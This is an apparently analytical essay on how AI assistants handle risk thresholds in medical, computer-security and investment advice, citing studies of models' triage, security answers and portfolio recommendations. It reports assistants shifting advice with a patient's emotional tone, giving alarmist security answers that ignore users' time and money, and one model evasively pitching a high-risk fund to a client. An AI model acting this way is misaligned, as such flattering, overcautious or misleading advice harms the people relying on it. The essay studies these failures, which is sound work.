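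Fear also changes with time. Iversen, Rosenlund and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten Norwegians for *Experiences of being diagnosed with unruptured intracranial aneurysm*, a median of eight years after a health survey had found their untreated aneurysms. Many remembered serious fear at first, but for most it had faded. One had been "terrified" before the first follow-up scan and put the aneurysm out of mind only after the last one, three or four years later. Ten people whose aneurysms never burst can't represent everyone with the diagnosis, and several years of fear is itself a harm. But a patient who chooses surgery in the first frightened week may be risking lasting harm to end a fear that would have faded without it.

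Reassurance didn't always help. One participant remembered being sceptical when a doctor said there was "nothing to worry about", because the doctor was relying on a single examination. The doctors running the survey had also applied a threshold without announcing it when they decided not to tell 21 other people about their aneurysms. They considered the risk of rupture low enough to ignore for patients of that age or state of health, and thought the news would not benefit them.

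Information can change both a patient's fear and their choice. In *Shared decision making for anticoagulation reduces anxiety and improves adherence*, patients with an irregular heartbeat had a structured discussion about whether to take blood thinners, which prevent strokes but can cause bleeding. Their average anxiety fell from 3.56 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, and the share who were undecided fell from 15.4% to 1.9%. If an assistant adjusts its advice to the fear a patient first expresses, it may be relying on a view the patient would abandon after one good conversation.

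An assistant shouldn't ignore anxiety either, because it may be medically relevant. *Postdiagnostic Anxiety and Depression Increase Rupture Risk and Mortality* (2026) compared 6,800 aneurysm patients who had a recent diagnosis of anxiety or depression with 6,800 similar patients who didn't. Ruptures occurred in 3.1% of the first group and 2.2% of the second. Other differences between the groups could explain the gap, and the result may not apply to someone who has no diagnosis but writes an anxious sentence in a prompt.

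### Emotion without a preference, and a preference without emotion

Researchers could separate respect for values from sycophancy by varying the patient's emotion and preference independently. A patient's values should decide close cases but not clear ones, and they should not change the estimates of *p* and *q*. If fear alters the stated probability, as anxious wording did when Jackson and colleagues asked chatbots what "rare" means, the model is not just applying the patient's values. Researchers could also test how the model handles mistaken beliefs, which a respectful answer would correct before deferring to the patient. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a similar test that labels each of a user's claims for validity, stakes and openness, so that graders can tell reasonable agreement from agreement with a claim that needed correcting.

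In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether emotional tone changes medical advice when patients state no new preference. They rewrote patients' descriptions in a more colourful or more anxious tone, and asked physicians and five older models whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit or needed a test. GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority verdict 91.7% of the time on the original descriptions, but its accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points on the colourful ones. Some rewrites may have changed the medical picture, so the researchers also analysed only the cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same. In these cases, averaged over changes of tone and gender, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, while the physicians' rose by 0.8. Selecting cases this way favours the physicians,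 but respect for patients' values still can't explain why the models changed their advice, because the patients had stated no new values. A friend's remark that "it's nothing serious" similarly shifted ChatGPT Health's advice.

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested preferences expressed without fear. Four models received a cancer case and a heart case, each with a calm sentence about what the patient valued, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5. They acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Statements about risk tolerance had the largest effect, about 1.2 points. When a preference implied a direction, DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved that way, and Gemini 3 Pro's did in 62.5% of cases. Making GPT-5.2 list the patient's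 values before it answered did not make its advice more responsive to them.

These figures are only a first estimate, because they come from two cases, each run once, and no clinician checked the ratings. They suggest that an assistant can mention a patient's values without giving them much weight. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2 rated its recommendations 3.5 on average, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated theirs 2.0. This 1.5-point gap is larger than the average effect of a stated preference in any of the four models, so in these two cases the choice of assistant could matter more than anything the patient said about their values.

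## When a security flaw is called low risk

An organisation can't fix every software flaw at once, because each fix takes staff time and may interrupt a service. Calling a flaw "low risk" usually means that it can wait for the next routine update. Whether it can depends partly on the flaw and partly on who runs the software, and security specialists have public methods for separating the two.

### One flaw in two organisations

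Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used program for encrypting internet connections. It let outsiders read information from a server's memory, which could include the private keys that protect the encryption. OpenSSL's developers fixed it in 2014.

Suppose a leisure centre ran the affected version on a server that only displayed its opening hours, and a power company ran it on a server where engineers logged in. The leisure centre's server would have held little in memory that wasn't already public, while the power company's might have held passwords for equipment that a whole city depends on. Both would have needed the same fix, but only the power company would have had a good reason to call staff in overnight.

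The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity on a scale up to 10. Its base score covers features of the flaw that are the same everywhere. Users can adjust the score for their own systems with separate environmental metrics, but a public database can't do that for them. INCIBE's *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), the Heartbleed entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a base score of 5.0 (medium) under version 2 of CVSS and 7.5 (high) under version 3. The leisure centre and the power company would both find the same scores there.

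CVSS doesn't recommend any action. Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting the Priorities*, point out that analysts often add a fixed cutoff, such as treating scores above 7.0 as urgent. The organisation sets that threshold, perhaps just by choosing a round number. With a cutoff of 7.0, Heartbleed could wait under version 2 of CVSS but not under version 3, although the flaw was the same.

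The cutoff also applies only to severity, which is part of the loss *L* in the rule *p* > *c*/*L*. Another public system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days, which is closer to *p*. Neither system includes *c*, the cost of installing the fix.

### A decision instead of a score

The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2022), developed it with Carnegie Mellon University and publishes its own version as a guide. Analysts answer four questions. Are attackers already using the flaw? Could they automate the attack? Would they gain partial or total control of the software? And how much would an attack harm the organisation's mission and people's well-being? A decision tree converts the answers into one of four outcomes:

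- **Track:** fix the flaw in the normal round of updates.
- **Track\*:** do the same, but watch more closely for changes.
- **Attend:** involve supervisors and fix it sooner than normal.
- **Act:** involve the organisation's leaders and fix it as soon as possible.

According to CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?*, no single answer represents the risk, but together the answers help a stakeholder work out how risky a flaw is to its own operation.

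The vulnerability database GCVE (2014) lists CISA's answers to the first three questions for Heartbleed: attackers are using it, they can automate the attack, and the flaw's technical impact is partial. The answer to the fourth depends on the organisation. The table shows what CISA's tree recommends for such a flaw at different stages. Its column headings use a leisure centre, a supermarket and a power plant, Al Haddad and colleagues' examples of low, medium and high impact.

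| Evidence of attacks | Leisure centre | Supermarket | Power plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Track | Track | Attend |
| Public demonstration only | Track | Track | Attend |
| Attackers are using the flaw | Attend | Attend | Act |

Before anyone had evidence of attacks, the leisure centre could have left Heartbleed for its next routine update, while the power plant should have moved faster. For some other flaws, the outcomes differ even more. If attackers are using a flaw that gives them total control, but they can't automate the attack, the outcome is Track for a low-impact organisation and Act for a high-impact one. The first three questions have 12 possible combinations of answers, and in 11 of them the outcome depends on the organisation.

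Although SSVC is "stakeholder-specific", the organisation supplies only the facts about itself. CISA decided where one level of urgency ends and the next begins. Two leisure centres that supplied the same facts would get the same outcome, even if their attitudes to risk were very different, unless one of them changed the decision tree.

CISA's tree also leaves out the cost of the precaution. The guide tells analysts to record how difficult a fix is to install, but the difficulty doesn't change the outcome. A power plant that must shut down for a day to install a fix gets the same "Act" as one that can install it in a minute. The tree therefore lets *L* vary between organisations but treats *c* as the same for all of them.

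CISA takes account of harm to other people when it rates a flaw's impact. If an attack would probably kill several people, CISA rates the impact as high even when the software contributes nothing to the organisation's essential work. An organisation that considered only its own losses would have a higher threshold than CISA.

The factual questions require judgement too. CISA's guide counts a leak of login credentials as "total" impact if the credentials would give an attacker total control. If analysts reached that conclusion about Heartbleed, the supermarket's outcome would rise from Attend to Act. Analysts also can't answer "unknown". When CISA lacks information, it makes the most reasonable assumption based on past events. Europe's food-safety assessors, by contrast, must report a probability as unknown if they can't estimate it.

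### Language models as security analysts

In October 2025, Al Haddad and colleagues reported a test of whether language models could do this work. They gave 384 real flaws to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. They used 12 prompt styles, from bare instructions to worked examples, and described each of the three organisations in turn. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 165,888 queries. The models answered the four SSVC questions, and a program then applied CISA's tree. The researchers compared the results with outcomes based on CISA's published answers and their own ratings for mission and well-being, which CISA doesn't publish.

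Every model overrated urgency more often than it underrated it. Only Gemini was right more often than it overrated urgency, with about 22,200 correct outcomes (54% of its queries) and 11,900 that were too urgent (29%). DeepSeek overrated urgency about 26,600 times (64%). GPT-4o mini did so about 6,300 times and Claude about 8,900 times. Both were right less often than that, which implies that many of their queries produced no outcome the researchers could score, perhaps because the prompts allowed the models to answer "unknown".

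The threshold for raising the alarm was CISA's. The models overrated urgency because of their answers about the flaw and the organisation, so this doesn't show that they had a low threshold of their own. The correct outcome was also usually Track, the lowest level, which a model can't underrate, so even random guesses would have overrated urgency more often than they underrated it.

The models were worst at rating a flaw's effect on mission and well-being, the question that makes SSVC specific to the stakeholder. The best score on this question was 0.43, compared with 0.79 for whether attackers were using the flaw, on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses and on which 1 is perfect. The prompts did describe the organisation, but only in generic terms, and the researchers had supplied the "correct" ratings themselves. Prompts with worked examples generally produced better answers.

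The models tended to overrate urgency, as the chatbots did in the psychiatric triage study, whereas ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies. Overrating can also be risky in computer security. Attackers use only about 2 to 7% of known flaws, so a team that treats too many as urgent may be slow to reach the dangerous ones. Gemini showed the usual trade-off, producing the most correct outcomes but also underrating urgency more often than any other model.

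Al Haddad and colleagues excluded the most expensive models of the time to save money, and all four they tested are now old. Researchers have since tested much newer models, but on a different task, in which the models answer security questions from the public.

### When ignoring security advice is rational

Ordinary users have no decision tree, but they do receive a great deal of advice. They hear that they should inspect web addresses, choose a different password for every account and take every browser warning seriously. Many don't. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that this is often a sensible response to advice that costs more than it saves. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed that advice is worth following only if

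cost of following it < reduction in the probability of harm × harm to a victim.

This is the same rule as before, adjusted for precautions that only partly work.

His main example was phishing, in which criminals use fake messages or websites to steal passwords. He estimated that it cost Americans $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. Even at the minimum wage, then $7.25 an hour, 33 cents was less than three minutes' pay. Advice about phishing that took longer than that to follow each year would use up time worth more than the money it could save.

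Victims also lose time, so Herley did a second calculation in minutes. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year, and he assumed that each victim spent 10 hours sorting out the problem. The average loss was 0.0037 × 600 minutes, or 2.22 minutes per user per year. Inspecting web addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long as it would save if it prevented every attack. Herley calculated that a minute a day from all 180 million adults, valued at twice the minimum wage, was worth $15.9 billion a year.

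For someone who would lose 10 hours to phishing, that daily minute is worth spending only if their chance of becoming a victim is above 365/600, or 61% a year. An adviser who recommends the habit to everyone applies a threshold of 0.37% or lower. Herley thought security experts made this mistake because they described the worst-case loss, which for phishing is about 270 times the average.

He was similarly doubtful about the rule against reusing passwords. Earlier research had found that people had about 25 accounts and used each password on 3.9 sites on average. Following the rule would give them 3.9 times as many passwords to remember, but would protect them only when someone stole a password from one site and could use it on another. Separate passwords would hardly help against malicious software that recorded everything the user typed.

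Herley wanted security experts to measure actual harm, drop outdated advice, rank the rest by importance and direct it at the people most at risk. He did not encourage people to ignore security advice, and he thought much of it was beneficial, leaving aside the effort of following it.

### Replies to Herley

Herley argued partly that banks usually refunded stolen money, so customers had little to lose. In the United States, federal rules limited a customer's liability for many unauthorised transfers to $50 if they reported the loss within two days. But a refund moves the loss to the bank, so a customer who ignores security advice for this reason is being careless with the bank's money.

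For phishing, this objection doesn't justify the daily minute. Herley's $60 million already included the banks' losses, and it was tiny compared with the $15.9 billion value of users' time. Banks also have indirect costs. Herley calculated that if a tenth of Wells Fargo's 48 million customers needed staff help to reset a password, at $10 each, the bank would spend $48 million. Adding similar costs for several banks would not close the gap.

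The objection is stronger for harms that his totals leave out. Criminals who take over an email account can use it to deceive the owner's friends, and a password reused at work can expose an employer's customers. Those friends and customers can't reduce the risk by being careful themselves. A user weighing the nuisance of another password against their own losses would leave out such harm, while CISA's tree would include it if it were serious enough.

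Some users also stand to lose far more than the average. At a 0.37% risk, the daily minute is worthwhile for someone who would lose the equivalent of about 1,640 hours of work, which is most of a full-time year. Few phishing victims lose that much, but someone might if their savings are in an account that no bank will refund.

Herley's evidence about passwords was thinner than his evidence about phishing. He took people's continued reuse of passwords as a sign that they had judged the risk well, but he admitted that nobody knew how many break-ins resulted from reuse, so those people lacked the data too. In *A fresh perspective on internet security* (2011) he was more guarded, calling it "unclear" whether the benefit of stronger passwords outweighed the effort they required. That effort has also changed for anyone who uses a password manager, which creates and remembers a separate password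 for each site.

Herley's argument is weakest against advice that people ask for. A user who asks whether a particular email is a scam already has a reason to suspect it, so the chance of harm is probably far above the yearly average for everyone. Checking the email takes a minute once, not every day. An assistant can therefore give the targeted advice Herley wanted, as long as it doesn't answer each question with a long list of precautions.

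### What assistants tell the public

*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 14,727 questions and requests about security or privacy in a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Some users wanted a verdict, as in "Is Temu the shopping app safe?" The researchers put 270 requests for advice to five models, ten times each, and had three AI models score the answers out of 10. GPT-5.5 averaged at least 7, or "good but improvable", on 98% of the requests, while Llama 4, an open model, did so on 47%.

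In an example from outside the main test, a user wrote that a site had HTTPS, the encryption behind the padlock symbol in a browser, so there was "nothing to worry about". Two replies rejected this, explaining that HTTPS stops others from reading data on its way to the site but doesn't show that the site is honest. One called it "a minimum baseline, not a green light". HTTPS would be much more reassuring to someone worried about strangers on a café's public Wi-Fi, because it protects against that danger. Both replies told the user to check the exact web address, the habit Herley had criticised as a daily task, and asked which site the user had in mind.

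The two replies disagreed about whether HTTPS also confirms that a site controls its web address. Good models also sometimes contradicted themselves in the main test, and Kim, Wu and colleagues worry that conflicting advice leaves people unsure whether to act. Consistency doesn't guarantee quality, though, since Llama 4 gave the most consistent answers of the five models but also the worst.

In *HelpBench*, Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at tone and at how much work the advice required. They rewrote 450 questions from Reddit and put each to 18 models five times. Experts wrote a marking scheme for every question, and an AI model used it to grade the answers. The average score was 82%, and the models did best on scams, at 88%. But 14% of the answers scored below 65%.

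Some of the poor answers were too alarming. One described an unfamiliar login as "incredibly alarming" and left out the possibility that a relative might share the account. A model told a user who suspected malware that "the safest course of action is to get rid of the device". Another user, who wanted more privacy on payment apps, got the suggestion to open an account at a different bank. These answers give almost no weight to the user's money and time, which was Herley's complaint about human experts.

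The marking schemes took off points for faults of delivery: wording that was too commanding, such as "you MUST do this", more recommended actions than the question called for, excessive detail, slang and exaggerated claims. GPT-5.3's answers had 13% of the possible faults, Claude Opus 4.6's had 19%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 32% and Qwen 3's 86%. These figures combine all the faults, so they can't show how often the models were alarmist.

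Other answers were falsely reassuring. One user moved sensitive files into an encrypted folder, then destroyed the folder, and asked whether all this was necessary. A sample reply called the method "thorough" and said the answer depended on the user's "threat model", meaning who might want the data and how hard they would try. It suggested simple deletion inside the folder for moderately sensitive data and extra measures for "maximum paranoia". This seems to let users set their own threshold, although "paranoia" is not a neutral name for a low one. But the reply failed to mention that moving a file can leave a recoverable copy outside the folder, so even users who chose carefully among its options would have misjudged their risk.

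The marking schemes include the experts' own thresholds, because the experts decided how many actions each question warranted. They also considered other people's interests. Meiklejohn and colleagues criticised models that told users to email a company executive about a lost account, since this might help one person but couldn't work for everyone.

They considered the failures involving domestic abuse the worst. In one case, models dismissed possible location tracking by a stalker as mere intimidation. In another, a user asked how to remove spyware, and most models gave technical instructions without mentioning that an abuser who suddenly loses access may become violent. Removing the spyware immediately could be more dangerous for that user than leaving it in place until they have a safety plan.

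## Investment advice and the risk the client says they will accept

CISA's decision tree and the usual advice about passwords apply a threshold that the user never chose, but investment advisers must find out how much risk a client is willing to take before recommending a product. The client therefore has some say in the threshold. Many people now ask chatbots about their finances. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which around half of adults in the United States and the United Kingdom reported using AI tools for financial guidance.

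### Willing to lose and able to lose

Risk tolerance is how much risk a person is willing to take, while risk capacity is how much loss their circumstances allow them to bear. Suppose two people each have $40,000 in a stock fund, and each would stay calm if it lost 30%. One is saving for a retirement 30 years away, and the other needs the money for a house in two years. They have the same tolerance, but the second person has less capacity, because a $12,000 loss could leave them unable to buy the house, while the first has decades to make it up.

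In the rule *p* × *L* > *c*, the precaution is to keep money out of stocks, and *c* is the growth the client gives up by doing so. *L* depends on both the client's tolerance, which is how much they mind a loss, and their capacity, which is how much damage the loss does. Investors can take this precaution by degrees, so an adviser's implied threshold shows up as the percentage of the portfolio in stocks.

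Regulators expect advisers to consider both how much risk a client wants to take and how much they can afford to take. *COBS 9A Suitability (MiFID and insurance-based investment products provisions)*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, allows firms to recommend only investments that suit the client's "risk tolerance and ability to bear losses". A firm that hasn't obtained this information must not make a recommendation. Since an investment has to fit both limits, the lower one applies, whether that is the risk the client wants or the risk they can afford.

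The US federal rule *Regulation best interest* requires brokers to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest. They must judge this from a profile that includes the customer's age, finances, time horizon and need for ready cash as well as risk tolerance. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission list much the same facts for investment advisers in *Standards of Conduct for Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers Care Obligations*.

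The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) is the most explicit that the client provides evidence about their risk tolerance and the firm decides whether an investment is suitable. Its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), which interpret the EU's main law on investment services, tell firms not to give clients the impression that the decision is the client's. Firms also shouldn't rely too heavily on how clients describe themselves. ESMA suggests asking how large a loss a client would accept over a given period, instead of whether they feel comfortable with risk.

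### What assistants assume when the client doesn't say

When a client states no risk tolerance, the assistant has to assume one. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, looked for such assumptions in three models from 2024. They asked each model 100 times to imagine being an individual investor and fill in a seven-question form from the brokerage Charles Schwab. GPT-4o had an average risk score of 24.7 and came out as a "moderately aggressive" investor. Gemini 1.5 Pro (20.0) and Llama 3.1 (19.7) came out as moderate. Gemini's answers hardly varied, while GPT-4o's varied most.

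The scores changed a great deal when the researchers described the investor. The three models scored between 7 and 13 when the investor had below-average wealth, and about 30 or 31 when the investor had above-average wealth. All three models are now old, and filling in a form as an imaginary investor is different from advising a real one.

In a newer study, Choukhmane and colleagues asked about 950 American adults to write requests for help with spending and investing, then gave the requests to GPT-5.2. Only 40% of the requests for investment advice mentioned a risk preference. The researchers then simulated people who followed the advice every year of their adult lives, and estimated which attitudes would best explain how those people saved and invested.

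The result was a risk-aversion coefficient of 5.3, which the researchers consider moderate. In the standard formula they used, a person with that coefficient would give up about 2.6% of their spending to avoid a coin toss that would raise or lower it by 10%. The same exercise gave 5.3 for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra and 5.1 for Gemini 3 Flash. This is a threshold inferred from advice, but it isn't a pure default because some of the people had stated a preference. The formula couldn't reproduce the fairly low stock shares that GPT-5.2 recommended to people between 25 and 45.

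GPT-5.2's assumptions depended partly on who seemed to be asking. It recommended a higher share of stocks to men than to women. To find out why, the researchers took requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added labels such as "I am a man". About two-thirds of the gap in diversified stock funds came from differences in what men and women wrote, and one-third came from the label alone. A man and a woman who mentioned their gender in otherwise identical requests could therefore get advice based on different risk thresholds, although neither had stated one. Labels for race made essentially no difference.

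### What "safe" and "low risk" can mean

"Safe" can mean that an investment is not a fraud, that it is unlikely to lose value by next year, or that it will probably have grown by retirement. A stock index fund is safe in the first sense but not the second. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) labels a US stock index fund, a government bond fund and a global stock fund all "low" risk. Its "medium" category includes a lending platform in Southeast Asia whose investors would have no regulatory means of recovering their money if it failed. All three funds do look low risk compared with that platform or an outright fraud. But an assistant that used the same label with someone saving for a house would hide the difference that matters most to them, which is between stocks and government bonds.

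GPT-5.2 used "safe" in two senses in one of its replies in Choukhmane and colleagues' study. The client was 26, earned $68,810, had $24,380 saved, and wanted to enjoy life more without sacrificing those savings. GPT-5.2 said the client could "safely" spend more, which was a judgment about the client's goals. It also recommended keeping an emergency fund in a savings account or money market fund because "it's for safety", which described how little such accounts fluctuate.

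For other savings, the reply suggested index funds if the client wouldn't need the money for at least five years and, for goals one to five years away, perhaps a short-term bond fund "if you can tolerate modest fluctuation". The client can check the five-year condition against their own plans. The condition about fluctuation is harder to use, because they can't tell from "modest" how much they might lose.

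An assistant can also mention the client's threshold without giving them anything to compare it with. In an example from *Machine Bullshit* (2025), researchers told GPT-4o mini, an older model, to pitch a high-risk fund with opaque strategies. The client assumed that the risks "aren't really a concern, right?" GPT-4o mini neither agreed nor corrected the client. It said that high returns often come with greater risk, called the fund potentially "an exciting opportunity", and advised the client to consider their risk tolerance carefully. The client can't apply that tolerance without knowing how much they could lose and how likely the loss is. These are individual replies, so they don't show how often assistants use such wording or what clients do after reading it.

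### When one answer decides most of the portfolio

Assistants behave differently when the client does state a tolerance. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings, debts, time horizon and risk tolerance varied independently. They asked four OpenAI models to divide each client's money among 20 products. They then trained simple statistical models to predict the allocations from the clients' details and measured how much each detail contributed to the predictions.

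The client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the predictive weight in GPT-4o's stock allocations, 69% in GPT-5.4 Nano's, 55% in GPT-5.4's and 54% in GPT-5.4 Mini's. Age and time horizon were mostly secondary, and income contributed very little. The models' advice therefore depended far more on the client's willingness to take risk than on their capacity for it. One exception was GPT-5.4's cash recommendations, which depended most on how much ready money the client already had. When the models had to search the web first, risk tolerance became less dominant for some products but not others, and the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios varied less from client to client.

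Fieberg and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in a larger group of models and, according to Ross and Lo, considered it broadly appropriate. That view has some merit, since the money belongs to the client. Ross and Lo reply that the suitability rules require advisers to assess capacity as well as tolerance. They add that people overstate their tolerance when markets are rising and understate it after losses. Ross and Lo's method can't show that any particular portfolio was wrong, and they don't claim that each client has a single correct portfolio.

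Choukhmane and colleagues' results are more favourable to the assistants. A third of the people they surveyed owned no stocks. In the simulation, following GPT-5.2's advice every year led nearly everyone to own some, mainly through diversified funds, and to hold a smaller share in stocks after about age 45. Virtually everyone had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. These outcomes match standard recommendations in the economics of lifetime saving.

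GPT-5.2 also raised one part of risk capacity, access to ready cash, without being asked. About 84% of its replies mentioned it, usually as an emergency fund, compared with 6% of the requests. An emergency fund increases risk capacity because someone who loses their job can live on it instead of selling stocks at a bad time.

The two studies are compatible. All of Ross and Lo's clients stated a risk tolerance, whereas most people in the survey did not mention one when asking about investments. An assistant may follow the client's attitude to risk if the client states one, and standard guidance when it knows little about that attitude. Choukhmane and colleagues also measured what would happen if people followed the advice perfectly for life, which few people would do.

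In the simulation, GPT-5.2 also tended to advise people on where to put new savings rather than on rebalancing what they already owned. If stock prices rose, stocks became a larger part of the portfolio, and clients could end up taking more risk than they had agreed to.

### The same client two years later

People don't always give the same answer when an adviser asks about risk a second time. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects an assistant's advice, using the US Survey of Consumer Finances, which interviewed the same households in 2007 and 2009. Both times, people chose one of four statements about risk, from taking "substantial financial risks" for substantial returns to taking none. In 3,712 households the same person answered both times, and 41% of these people changed their answer.

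The 2008 financial crisis came between the interviews, so some people probably changed their minds. But the average answer barely moved, so the crisis did not push everyone in the same direction.

In October 2026, the researchers described 800 of these households to seven models and asked what percentage of each household's financial assets should be in stocks. They gave each model two versions of every household, one with the 2007 answer about risk and one with the 2009 answer, and kept all other facts at their 2007 values. As a check, they also sent the same prompt twice for each of the first 200 households. The table shows the average change in the recommended stock share, in percentage points.

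| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Same prompt sent twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

When the client's answer about how much risk they would accept changed, the share of assets the models recommended holding in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points. For one sample client, aged 46 with $37,000 in financial assets, that would move between $9,000 and $13,000 into or out of stocks. Randomness in the models explains little of this, since repeating a prompt moved the recommended share by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

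The result held when the researchers reworded the prompt, and also in a sample without a financial crisis. In that sample, 171 people in Basel and Berlin rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, then did so again six months later. Changing only the rating moved the models' advice by 11 to 18 points on average.

The advice changed most for younger clients, by an average of 20 points for people under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models also limited the share of stocks they recommended to older clients. In a further test, clients with the highest rating of 10 got an average recommendation of 85% stocks if they were under 40 and 55% if they were 60 or older. So these models did consider age, which affects capacity for risk. But for clients with a rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended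 no stocks, whatever the client's age, wealth or time horizon.

Anyone who follows a single answer closely will pass on its errors. Bakshi and colleagues don't claim that human advisers do better, and they cite research in which advisers often gave similar portfolios to clients with different profiles. Such advice would be steadier, but it would reflect the adviser's threshold more than the client's.

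### How much one answer should count

Advice ought to change when a client's attitude really changes. A new answer is some evidence of that, and how much evidence depends on how reliable such answers are. Bakshi and colleagues estimated this with classical test theory, a branch of statistics about imperfect measurements. It treats an answer *x* as the client's true attitude *t* plus random noise *e*:

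*x* = *t* + *e*.

If people's attitudes stay the same and the noise is independent each time, the correlation between their two answers equals the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences in attitude. This share, the reliability *ρ*, was 0.47 in the survey. Facts such as age, income and wealth predicted a 0.21 share of the variation (*R*²).

Suppose the answers contain 100 units of variation. Attitude accounts for 47 of them and noise for 53. The facts predict 21 units, all of which belong to attitude, because the method assumes that noise has nothing to do with the facts. That leaves 79 units that the facts don't predict, made up of 26 units of attitude and 53 of noise. The share of this remainder that comes from attitude is

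*λ* = (*ρ* − *R*²)/(1 − *R*²) = (0.47 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21) = 0.33.

This means that when a client's answer differs from what their circumstances would predict, an adviser should move their estimate about a third of the way from the prediction to the answer. If similar people typically choose level 2 on the four-level scale and this client chooses level 3, the best estimate of the client's attitude is about 2.33. If the client's answer later changes by one level, the estimate should change by a third of a level.

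To turn this into advice, the researchers also needed to know how many stocks each model would recommend for a given attitude. They measured this by telling the models that answers to the risk question were very reliable. Without that assurance, five models had reacted 96 to 100% as strongly to the answer, so they had apparently already treated it as nearly perfect. Claude Haiku 5.5 had reacted 89% as strongly and Claude Sonnet 5.5 77%, far above the 33% that *λ* would justify. By this standard, the seven models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have.

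The measured changes in advice don't depend on these assumptions, but the claim that the changes were excessive does. For example, a model might have ignored the assurance. Some of the changes between 2007 and 2009 were probably real, in which case the true reliability is above 0.47. If it were 0.8, higher than in any study of a single risk question the researchers knew of, *λ* would be 0.75. Six models would still have overreacted, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 would have been about right. The standard also tests only whether a model's advice is consistent with its own views, not whether those views are good.

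### A warning and a question

The researchers first tried warning the models that answers to the risk question were "not very reliable" and that about 4 in 10 people later choose a different statement. The warning reduced the average change in advice by 4 to 9 points for six of the seven models. But clients who had said they would take no financial risk were now advised to put 22% in stocks on average, up from 4%. At the two most adventurous levels, the recommended share of stocks fell by 6 to 8 points.

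The models moved every client towards a generic middle portfolio and gave more weight to age, whereas a discount based on *λ* would have moved each client towards the attitude that their own circumstances predict. When the models discounted a client's threshold, they replaced it with something like their own.

Asking more questions might help, depending on the questions. When Bakshi and colleagues added three answers about how likely the client was to make particular investments, the models recommended 6 to 12 points less in stocks, but most models' advice was not detectably steadier relative to the differences between clients. In theory, several questions about the same attitude should work better, though the researchers did not test this. Averaging three equally reliable answers would cut the noise in the example above from 53 units to about 18, and *λ* would rise from 26/79 to 26/44, or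 about 0.6.

UK regulators are making it easier for firms to ask clients fewer questions. The FCA's *Simplifying the pensions and investment advice rules* (2026), published in December, sets out final rules for simpler and more limited advice, which take effect in June 2027. The FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service's *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice* confirms that firms won't need complex psychometric tools or detailed questionnaires to assess a client's attitude to risk. The proposals behind the rules also allowed a "proportionate approach" to the client's ability to bear losses, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on simplifying pensions and investment advice rules* (2026). Shorter forms could bring advice to people who now get none, but they could also make the decision depend more on a single unreliable answer.

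One more question may be enough if it asks why the client's answer changed. In their last test, Bakshi and colleagues showed the models 200 households' previous answers about risk, each with a new answer one level away. An adviser then asked whether the difference reflected a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty. The scripts included one in which the client had misunderstood and the old answer still held, and another in which the client had deliberately changed their mind. The table shows how far the recommended stock share moved on average, in percentage points, compared with the advice for a client whose answer hadn't changed.

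| What the model received | Client had made a mistake | Client had changed their mind |
|---|---|---|
| The new answer only | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| The new answer and the warning | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| The new answer and the client's explanation | 1.9 | 36.8 |

Good advice would not change in the first case but would change in the second. The warning roughly halved the change in both cases because it gave the models no way to distinguish them. The client's explanation cut the unwanted change from 33.5 points to 1.9 and slightly increased the wanted one. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked about as well, so the improvement came from the information, not the conversation.

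Real clients will be harder to advise than these scripted ones, who knew what they thought and said so clearly. None of the scripted clients chose "uncertainty", the third explanation the question offered, though many real ones might. The researchers also supplied the question, so the test doesn't show that an assistant would think to ask it. And an assistant needs to have the client's earlier answer to notice that it has changed.

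### Correcting the client or overruling them

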